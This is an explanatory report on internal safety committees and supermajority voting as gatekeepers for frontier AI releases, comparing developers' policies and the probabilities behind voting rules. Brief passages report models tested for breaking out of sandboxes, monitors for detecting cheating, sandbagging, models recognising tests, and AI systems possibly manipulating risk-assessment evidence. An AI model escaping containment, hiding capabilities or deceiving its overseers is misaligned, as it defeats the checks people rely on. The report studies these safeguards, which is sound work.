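# Internal safety committees with supermajority voting as gatekeepers for frontier AI releases

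## What a release gatekeeper is and why the voting rule matters

An internal safety committee acts as a gatekeeper when an AI developer cannot release a new model without the committee's approval. The committee is made up of the developer's own staff. Under supermajority voting, approval takes more than a simple majority, such as two thirds of the members, so a minority can stop a release that most of the committee supports.

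The arrangement is mainly a design option, since no developer of advanced AI appears to have published a rule requiring a supermajority for a release. Several have internal groups that review a model's risks before an executive or a board decides whether to release it, and this practice is the natural comparison.

### Frontier models and the stages of release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because that level keeps rising, some legislators have set a fixed threshold based on computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

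Developers can widen access to a model in steps, and "release" may refer to any of them. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model for practical work. Under limited access, selected customers or outside testers can use it too. General availability opens it to anyone who signs up, but the weights, the numerical parameters set in training that determine the model's outputs, stay on servers the developer controls. With open weights, the developer publishes these parameters, and anyone who downloads them can run, alter and share the model.

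This report counts internal use as a release, although under the California Act to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies can use their most capable systems to speed up AI research, so choices about internal use affect which models the public later gets, and how soon, and that outsiders cannot scrutinise those choices. Outsiders also know far less about how developers make these choices than about external releases, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, acknowledges the same gap.

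OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, outlined its own procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model may advance. The California Act also covers internal use indirectly, by requiring large developers to explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". A committee whose charter used only the Act's definition of "deploy" would have no vote on internal use.

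The harm from a mistaken release depends partly on whether the developer can reverse it. A developer that hosts a model can tighten its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once committed to replacing a deployed model with a less capable one if it could not bring the risk down by other means. The commitment appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But withdrawal does not undo what users have already done with the model, and it may not remove the capability from the world. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, warned in its policy that others can extract a model's reasoning at scale and use it to reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computing power than the original took.

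A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks then spread irreversibly across borders, and users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also describes this access as permanent, and proposes a tiered approach in which developers defer an open release that they cannot make safe. As a hypothetical example, a developer with a voting committee could reasonably require more votes to publish weights than to run a trial with selected customers.

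### From test to decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. The earliest dates from September 2023. Frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but California now requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow one. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May to explain how its practices fit California's requirements and the European Union's code of practice.

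Developers usually start with a threat model, a plausible account of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and derive capability thresholds from it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

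To learn which thresholds a model has crossed, testers try to draw out its full ability. They may give it tools. They may also test a version that seldom refuses harmful requests, because a model that refuses in a test may still answer an attacker who finds the right prompt. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs, restricting access or protecting the weights more tightly. Staff test these safeguards too.

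The results then go into a written file. Google DeepMind writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's reviewers receive one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and use them to assess residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Someone then makes a go/no-go decision to approve the release, attach conditions to it, ask for more work or hold the model back. Monitoring after release can reopen that decision.

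Very little of a gatekeeper's decision is mechanical. xAI set a numerical limit for deployment, an answer rate below one in twenty on restricted biology and chemistry questions. But many of the other policies that METR compared use phrases such as an "acceptable level" of risk, so somebody has to judge whether the evidence supports them. That evidence has become harder to interpret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A safety case cannot exclude unknown risks, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cautions that relying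 on one may create a false sense of safety.

Competent reviewers can read the same file and disagree about whether to release the model. A voting rule determines the outcome when they do. It is much less helpful against shared errors, which many members make because they rely on the same flawed evidence.

### Where the decision lies

The go/no-go decision can rest with management, the board of directors, or an outside body such as a government. In the policies that METR compared, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere left final approval to executives or their designees, while Naver, a South Korean internet company, left it to the board or a risk management committee. Directors have legal duties and powers over management that a staff committee lacks. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited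 how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

These powers can overlap. OpenAI's executives decide on releases, but The Decoder reported a 2024 change that lets the board's safety committee, together with the full board, delay a release until the company has addressed security concerns.

A staff committee is part of management even when its vote is binding. Its members work for the company whose product they are judging, and the chief executive or the board can override their vote. How hard it is to override the vote may matter as much as the share of votes required.

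Many review groups do not have a binding vote. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a breach at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI still said that the advisory group had a reviewing role and that the board's safety committee had an overseeing role.

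A voting threshold is binding only if a release requires the committee's approval. Suppose an advisory committee needs a two-thirds majority to recommend a release and splits five to four in favour. It would not recommend the release, but the executive could still go ahead. If the committee's approval were required, the same vote would block the release. The approval procedures that METR quotes from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Naver name the people or bodies that decide, but none of them states a share of votes.

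### Six votes out of nine

If a release needs six votes from a committee of nine and all nine members vote, any four can stop it by voting against it, because at most five votes remain in favour. Four is the blocking minority, the smallest number of members who can stop a release. For a committee of *n* members in which approval takes *q* votes, the blocking minority is *n* − *q* + 1.

| Required share, nine members | Votes needed to approve | Members who can stop a release |
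|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 5 |
| Two thirds | 6 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 7 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1 |

All of this assumes an approval rule, under which a release needs the stated share in favour. A supermajority requirement has the opposite effect under a blocking rule, because the release goes ahead unless the stated share votes against it. If blocking took six votes, four members who wanted the release could get it through against five who did not. If a company announced "a two-thirds vote on safety" without saying which rule it meant, the public would not know whether two-thirds had to vote to approve a release or to block it.

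The main reason to require a supermajority under an approval rule is that a false approval may do far more harm than a false refusal. A false refusal holds back a model that is safe enough, so the developer loses revenue and time, and the public waits for any benefits. A false approval releases an unsafe model. The California Act illustrates the possible harms by defining a catastrophic risk as one involving the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident.

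Suppose, for illustration, that approving an unsafe model does twenty times as much harm as refusing a safe one, and let *p* be the chance that the model is unsafe. Releasing it then has an expected harm of 20*p*, and holding it back has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Release is the better choice only if *p* is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. A committee member who thinks the model is 80 percent likely to be safe should therefore vote no.

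By itself, this argument supports having cautious voters more than it supports requiring a supermajority. A committee of nine could decide by simple majority and still be very hard to satisfy if each member insisted on 95 percent confidence. There are at least two plausible further reasons to require a supermajority. Knowledge may be uneven, so that the three or four members who understand biological weapons see a danger that the rest miss. Staff may also lean towards yes because their employer wants to ship a product, which would make a bare majority weak evidence that the model is safe.

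But delaying a release has drawbacks, even when the delay is justified. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its standards. A committee's refusal also may not remove the danger, since the company can still use the model internally.

Under an approval rule, the model stays unreleased if the committee deadlocks. The deadlock may be hard to break if the four opponents object for different reasons and no single change to the model or its safeguards would win a sixth vote. A small bloc could also hold out for something unrelated to the release, such as a larger budget for its own team.

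A committee vote can also make it unclear who is responsible for a bad decision. Cohere's policy, as METR quotes it, gives the chief scientist final authority over whether a product is ready, so after a failure everyone knows who approved it. If six of nine committee members approve a release, each can blame the other five, and the chief executive can blame all six. Recording votes by name would make responsibility clearer, but it would also show management which employees had voted against a launch.

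## How developers decide on releases today

At the largest AI developers, one or two executives usually make the final decision on a release after staff have assessed the risks. No published rule at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI appears to require a supermajority or any other share of votes. Any of these companies could have a voting rule in an unpublished charter, but outsiders can hold a company only to its published rules, which mostly specify who writes the risk assessment and who signs it.

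### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The closest thing OpenAI has to an internal safety committee is its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders who recommend safeguards. OpenAI introduced the group after the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. At that time, the chief executive both received the group's advice and appointed its members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

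*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that Altman or a designated alternative, rather than the group, makes the go/no-go decision. The board's safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI's summary of the group's role describes recommendations but does not mention votes. A recommendation might need a majority or a consensus, or the chair might sum up the discussion. The difference matters even for an advisory body, because a chief executive who receives a recommendation to release may not learn that almost half the group wanted to wait.

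The group's reach also depends on which dangers OpenAI's framework covers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritises a capability if the severe harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI left several other capabilities in a research category because it did not think they met the criteria yet, including long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It removed persuasion from the framework and now deals with it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

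A committee with a binding vote would have these limits too if its charter used the same list. Members who thought a model was dangerously persuasive might have no grounds under the charter to vote against its release. The list can also become outdated. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone (isolating a model from other systems) to contain highly capable models. Containment failures arguably have as much to do with autonomy and undermined safeguards, both of which were in the research category in 2025, as with cybersecurity.

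### A review at each stage

The evidence in OpenAI's safety reviews changes as a model moves from research to internal and then external use. During research, staff cannot yet trust the model to behave as its developers intend (its alignment), so they rely on containment. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, runs them on virtual machines with restricted privileges, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to break out, reach the internet or contact other agents it has isolated them from.

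Once employees start using a model for practical work, containment has to loosen, and reviewers need better evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. It also tests how reliably its monitors can detect cheating or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Cheating is easier to detect when a model writes out its intention to cheat. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and the access it will have.

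A voting committee that followed this sequence would vote on the same model several times, and approval at one stage would not guarantee approval at the next. Members satisfied that a sandbox was secure could still vote against giving the model to thousands of employees. The first votes might also need different expertise from later ones, since a network security specialist can judge containment better than a biologist can.

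It is less clear who carries out OpenAI's reviews. The company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This may just be loose drafting, or it may mean that only some decisions reach the group. Whoever selects those decisions would then have a good deal of gatekeeping power, because even a committee that required eight votes out of nine could not block a release that nobody sent to it.

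The group also relies on other people for its evidence. In the original design, OpenAI's Preparedness team evaluated the models and the group reviewed the team's work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved that team in July and moved its senior employees to other teams. OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). By OpenAI's account, then, one person manages the research leaders for all three areas the framework tracks. This may improve coordination, but a mistake by that person could affect everything the group reads.

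In May, OpenAI published a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It said then that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessments draw on model evaluations, outside research, consultation with internal and external experts, experience with other deployed models, and investigations of serious incidents. A reviewer could therefore object to a release because of what happened with an earlier model, even if the new one had passed its tests.

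OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework may change these arrangements. The company said in August that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That is a reason to give any gatekeeper a say before internal use, when commercial pressure to launch may also be lower.

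### Two officers at Anthropic

Anthropic leaves the decision to two people rather than a committee. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The officer is a staff member responsible for implementing the policy. Anthropic does not state in the policy who appoints the officer or what happens if the two disagree.

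The process begins with a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The two officers receive the report with this feedback. After approving the report, they send it with the internal feedback and their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints a majority of the directors.

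The employees who comment on the draft have no vote, so the officers can approve it even if all of them object. But written feedback can convey things that a tally of votes cannot. If one specialist finds a serious flaw in a biology test and eight colleagues find nothing wrong, a vote of eight to one would pass the release under a two-thirds or three-quarters rule. A chief executive who read the specialist's comment might stop it. A committee would need a way to make its members address such an objection before they voted.

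Anthropic requires more approvals when a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to move forward. In such an analysis, a developer argues that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risk that other companies' systems already pose. For example, if a rival already sells a model that can help attackers break into computer networks, Anthropic might argue that releasing a similar model would do little further harm. In these cases, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and how the comparison affected its assessment.

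This is somewhat like a supermajority rule, because it makes approval harder when a company could easily talk itself into a release. The weak point is the word "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people whose approval would normally be enough appears to decide whether the extra approvals are needed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant development and deployment decisions for individual models, based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, but it does publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public.

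Some scrutiny of internal use can come after the decision to deploy a model. Once Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may therefore be using the model before anyone outside the company can read about its risks. If Anthropic deployed the model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must describe how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on that process.

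The August report also indicates what the officers have to judge. Its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight main claims, and much of the wording is a matter of degree. For example, unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely", while catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two careful readers could accept all the test results and still disagree about whether this is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could lead all the readers to make the same mistake.

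Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. A model may find errors that people miss, but it comes from the same developer as the systems under review. In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends that developers consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence if such systems come to do much of the research behind risk assessments. A safety committee would need to know which parts of the material it reviews came from a model.

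### How firmly the policy binds Anthropic

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reviewed the version of the policy that Anthropic introduced in February 2026. He counted the approvals by senior officers, the board and the Trust among the parts that matter most, and called them "veto points". But he also argued that nothing in the policy was a real commitment, because Anthropic could change it at any time. He is right that the company can rewrite its own rules, but the two officers cannot do so alone. They propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

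The policy is also voluntary. Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as California's in separate compliance documents, and critics have objected to the split. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy work, that its compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic had shown it would write one document for the law and another "for real". A company could likewise describe its committee and voting rule in a voluntary policy but leave them out of the document that regulators enforce.

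Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus did not plainly identify who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. The scaling policy does specify who decides, but the board can amend it, so it gives outsiders less assurance than a rule in the company's charter would.

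### Delays without a vote

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced two further restraints that do not depend on a committee. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports both measures in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

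The waiting period is an alternative to a vote. It gives reviewers two weeks to study the finished model before it contributes to its successors, and no one has to win an argument to get that time. Someone still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, though. Two weeks is also short, and Anthropic calls the measure experimental. The wait covers only research on improving capabilities, so employees could presumably use the model for other work in the meantime.

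The six-week delay came earlier than a release committee would normally get involved. According to Lotz, Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and was not responding to a security incident. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the competition, a chief executive can sometimes accept a real commercial cost without a committee forcing the decision.

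But a chief executive who can order a delay can usually end it too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Amodei also writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A rule that allowed a minority of staff to keep a delay in place would address part of this problem, as long as management could not override them.

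### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, gives committees a larger role. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff were to draw up a response plan when tests suggested that a model was close to a dangerous capability threshold, and a corporate governance body was to review and approve it. The company named three such bodies: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If the model had reached a threshold, general release had to wait until the appropriate body found the safety case adequate. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments.

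These councils are more like gatekeepers than OpenAI's advisory group is, because a release depends on their approval. Senior managers have led them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The 2025 framework did not specify what share of votes approval required or which council was the appropriate one for a given model. The choice of council would matter if one was stricter than another.

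As METR's comparison showed, Microsoft leaves final approval to executives or their delegates. It also formed a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, on which representatives of both companies reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before major releases. One possible advantage over a single-company committee is that Microsoft's representatives did not owe their jobs to OpenAI's chief executive. But both companies stood to profit from a launch, so the board was hardly independent. Its voting rules do not appear to be public.

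It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. In November 2026, OpenAI named its own advisory group and its board's safety committee as bodies that may review its decisions to advance a model, but it did not mention the joint board. This suggests that the joint board no longer has a regular part in those decisions, though the companies may not have dissolved it.

Meta's framework of February 2025 gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a release, ask for more testing or require stronger safeguards. Research and product teams first reviewed the remaining risk, with help from other specialists where necessary. xAI relied more on numerical limits, such as its cap on answers to restricted questions, and on assigning particular risks to designated staff. A numerical limit can stop a release without a vote, but only for a danger that people already know how to measure.

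### How the published rules score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores what twelve companies promised in their frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score is supported by quotations and reasons. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them, and organises decisions and oversight.

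Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practice found in the group on every criterion would score 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance. The median governance score was only 20 percent, further below the combined score than in any other area. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can copy governance practices from older industries, while some of the methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. By the same reasoning, a developer could adopt a voting rule without any new science.

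OpenAI's results show why it helps to distinguish a committee from a decision procedure. The company scored 0 percent for having a management risk committee and 75 percent for its go/no-go decision protocols. The researchers apparently did not count the Safety Advisory Group as a management risk committee. Both scores can be right because a company can set out clearly how its chief executive decides without giving a group of managers any responsibility for the result.

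Other forms of internal challenge were also scarce. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent because it described a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development.

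The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a thin document may be more careful in practice than one with a thorough document. The researchers acknowledge this. They add that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. The results are also a year old, and Anthropic's 34 percent applies to a policy it has since rewritten.

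Vague wording also has legal consequences. Under California's law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A voting rule would be unusually easy to check. If a framework required six votes and the company released a model with five, a regulator would not need to argue about the meaning of "appropriate". This is a good reason for the public to want such a rule, and may partly explain why companies have not published one.

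### The closest equivalents to a supermajority

Anthropic's joint sign-off is formally the strictest of these arrangements if both officers have to agree. It then works like a unanimity rule on a committee of two, so one refusal stops the release. When the board and the Trust must also approve, either of them can stop it too. But the number of people who can formally stop a release is a poor guide to whether any of them would, because a lone officer who disagrees with the chief executive is much more exposed than four committee members who vote no together.

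Google DeepMind would have to change the least to adopt a supermajority rule, at least under its 2025 framework. Its councils already had to approve certain releases, so it could add a two-thirds requirement and specify which council votes. OpenAI would first have to make releases conditional on the Safety Advisory Group's approval, which would take the final decision away from its chief executive. Anthropic would need to create a committee and decide whether its vote replaced the two signatures or was required in addition to them.

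## How a supermajority changes the chance of a wrong decision

Requiring more votes to approve a release makes a committee less likely to approve an unsafe model and more likely to refuse a safe one. The size of each effect depends on how well members can tell safe models from unsafe ones and whether they tend to make mistakes on the same models. Both effects can be calculated for a hypothetical committee of nine.

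### Nine members with imperfect judgement

Suppose all nine members vote, and each votes yes with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that among safe models, and likewise among unsafe ones, one member's vote doesn't help predict another's. A real developer would struggle to measure these probabilities, because it seldom learns whether a model it held back would have done harm.

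The binomial formula gives the chance of each possible vote. If each of *n* members votes yes with probability *a*, the chance of exactly *k* yes votes is

C(*n*, *k*) × *a*^*k* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. There are 84 ways to pick six members out of nine, so the chance that an unsafe model gets exactly six yes votes is 84 × 0.3^6 × 0.7^3, or 2.1 percent. Seven, eight or nine votes would also be enough under a six-vote rule, and they add another 0.4 percent. The chance of a false approval is therefore 2.5 percent. The same sum with 0.8 in place of 0.3 gives the chance that the committee approves a safe model, which is 91.4 percent.

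| Votes needed, out of nine | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 98.0% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 91.4% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 43.6% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 13.4% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six prevents about three quarters of false approvals and increases refusals of safe models by only 6.6 percentage points. Requiring a seventh vote lowers false approvals by another 2.1 points but increases refusals of safe models by a further 17.6 points. A committee that requires unanimity almost never approves an unsafe model, but it also refuses about 87 percent of safe ones.

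Better judgement can reduce approvals of unsafe models as much as requiring an extra vote does, without refusing more safe models. If clearer test reports cut a member's chance of approving an unsafe model from 0.3 to 0.2, the six-vote rule would approve only 0.3 percent of unsafe models, slightly fewer than the seven-vote rule approves when that chance is 0.3. The committee would still approve 91.4 percent of safe models.

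### Votes to approve and votes to block

These figures assume an approval rule, which requires six votes to release a model. Under a blocking rule, which requires six votes to stop a release, four yes votes are enough to release a model, and an unsafe one passes in 27.0 percent of cases. That is more than ten times the rate under the approval rule, and well above the 9.9 percent under a simple majority. If blocking requires seven votes, the rate rises to 53.7 percent.

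A blocking rule has the advantage of rarely stopping a safe model. When six votes are needed to block, 99.7 percent of safe models pass. Such a rule could suit a decision where delay is the greater danger, such as whether to install an urgent security fix.

A committee could also require a supermajority both to approve a release and to refuse it. In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2006) argue that the common complaint about supermajorities, that they are arbitrary and favour the status quo, applies only to the usual one-sided rules and not to symmetrical ones like this. A symmetrical rule, however, often gives no verdict. If the committee of nine needs six votes to approve and six to refuse, it reaches no verdict on 24.5 percent of unsafe models and 8.3 percent of safe ones.

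For a release committee, reaching no verdict may be quite useful. A five-to-four split suggests that the evidence is unclear, so the developer could keep the model unreleased and order more tests. The chance of a false approval would still be 2.5 percent at the first vote, although repeated votes on the same model would give it more chances to be wrongly approved.

### The jury theorem and the size of the committee

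A single member of the invented committee approves 30 percent of unsafe models. Three such members deciding by simple majority approve 21.6 percent, nine approve 9.9 percent, and 25 approve 1.7 percent. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of a family of such theorems. The theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

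Enlarging a committee does not always make a supermajority rule more reliable. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) proves that a rule requiring a fixed share of votes can fail even in an enormous group. In a very large version of the invented committee, about 80 percent of members would vote for a safe model and about 30 percent for an unsafe one. A two-thirds requirement lies between these figures, so a larger committee makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. A five-sixths requirement (about 83 percent) lies above both, so a larger committee is more likely to refuse safe models that most of its members support.

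The same fraction of yes votes also provides different amounts of evidence in committees of different sizes. One measure of that evidence is how many times more likely the vote is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. In the example, a yes vote from exactly two-thirds of the members is about twice as likely with a safe model in a committee of three, 8.4 times as likely in a committee of nine, and 70 times as likely in a committee of eighteen.

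List recommends thinking about the margin between the two sides instead. If members are equally good at recognising both possibilities, each yes vote cancels one no vote, and only the difference between them counts as evidence. A jury that splits 507 to 493 therefore gives slightly stronger evidence than one that votes 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. This strange result depends on the 1,000 jurors judging independently, which is hard to believe of any real group that size.

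List also shows that when members recognise one possibility more reliably than the other, the margin alone no longer determines how strongly a vote indicates that a model is safe. The nine members in the example are slightly better at recognising safe models than unsafe ones. A 3–0 vote is 19 times more likely with a safe model than with an unsafe one, but a 6–3 vote, which has the same margin, is only 8.4 times more likely. A developer would therefore do better to set the required number of votes and the number of members together than to adopt a fraction alone. Absences change the number of members voting, so a quorum rule has to cover them.

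### Choosing the number of votes

A supermajority needs some justification, because a simple majority does well when both kinds of mistake matter equally. *A note on the possible advantage of size flexibility in committees* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) describes it as well known that simple majority is always superior to unanimity for a fixed number of decision makers. The usual comparison treats the two options symmetrically, but a release committee has to allow for one mistake doing more harm than the other and for the chance that most of the models it reviews are safe.

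Let *p* be the chance that a model is unsafe before anyone votes, and let *R* be the cost of a false approval divided by the cost of a false refusal. After *k* yes votes, the expected cost of releasing the model is proportional to *p* × *R* × P(*k* | unsafe), where P(*k* | unsafe) is the chance of getting *k* yes votes if the model is unsafe. The expected cost of refusing it is proportional to (1 − *p*) × P(*k* | safe). Release is the better choice if

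P(*k* | safe) / P(*k* | unsafe) > *R* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The left side is the strength of the evidence from the vote, and the right side is the strength the committee needs. When one member switches from no to yes, the left side grows by a factor of (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.2), or about 9.3. The best threshold is the smallest number of yes votes that makes the left side larger than the right.

Suppose that *p* is 10 percent and a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal. The right side is then 100 × 0.1 / 0.9, or 11.1. Six yes votes are 8.4 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, which is below 11.1. Seven are 78 times as likely, so the best threshold is seven. If a false approval is 1,000 times as bad, the right side rises to 111 and the committee should require eight.

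| Votes needed | How many times likelier this vote is if the model is safe | Best threshold if a false approval costs this many false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | About 1 to 8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | About 8 to 75 |
| 7 | 78 | About 75 to 700 |
| 8 | 731 | About 700 to 6,600 |
| 9 | 6,819 | About 6,600 to 61,000 |

The ranges are wide, which helps a developer that can only guess how many times worse a false approval is than a false refusal. One executive could put the ratio at 100 and another at 600, and they could still agree on seven votes. The threshold also depends on the prior chance that a model is unsafe. At a ratio of 100, six votes are enough if only 1 percent of models are unsafe, but the committee should require eight if half of them are.

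If the ratio is above about 61,000, even a unanimous vote of this committee does not justify a release. List finds the same kind of limit for juries. In one of his cases, each juror is right 60 percent of the time, one defendant in a thousand is guilty, and the court wants to be 99 percent sure before it convicts. Guilty votes must then outnumber not-guilty votes by at least 29. A jury with fewer than 29 members cannot reach that margin, but a jury of 600 can reach it with 315 guilty votes, or 52.5 percent.

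*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for a more general case, in which members can differ in skill and a member's skill can depend on which option is correct, as it does in the example. The calculation above assumes that all members have the same skills, so it makes no difference who votes yes.

When members differ in skill, the best rule gives more weight to the votes of the more skilled. If *a* is a member's chance of approving a safe model and *b* the chance of approving an unsafe one, the weight is the logarithm of *a*(1 − *b*) / [*b*(1 − *a*)]. A specialist who approves 95 percent of safe models and 5 percent of unsafe ones should have about 2.6 times the weight of an ordinary member. A developer could write such weights into its rules, but it would have to rank its own staff by reliability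 with very little data.

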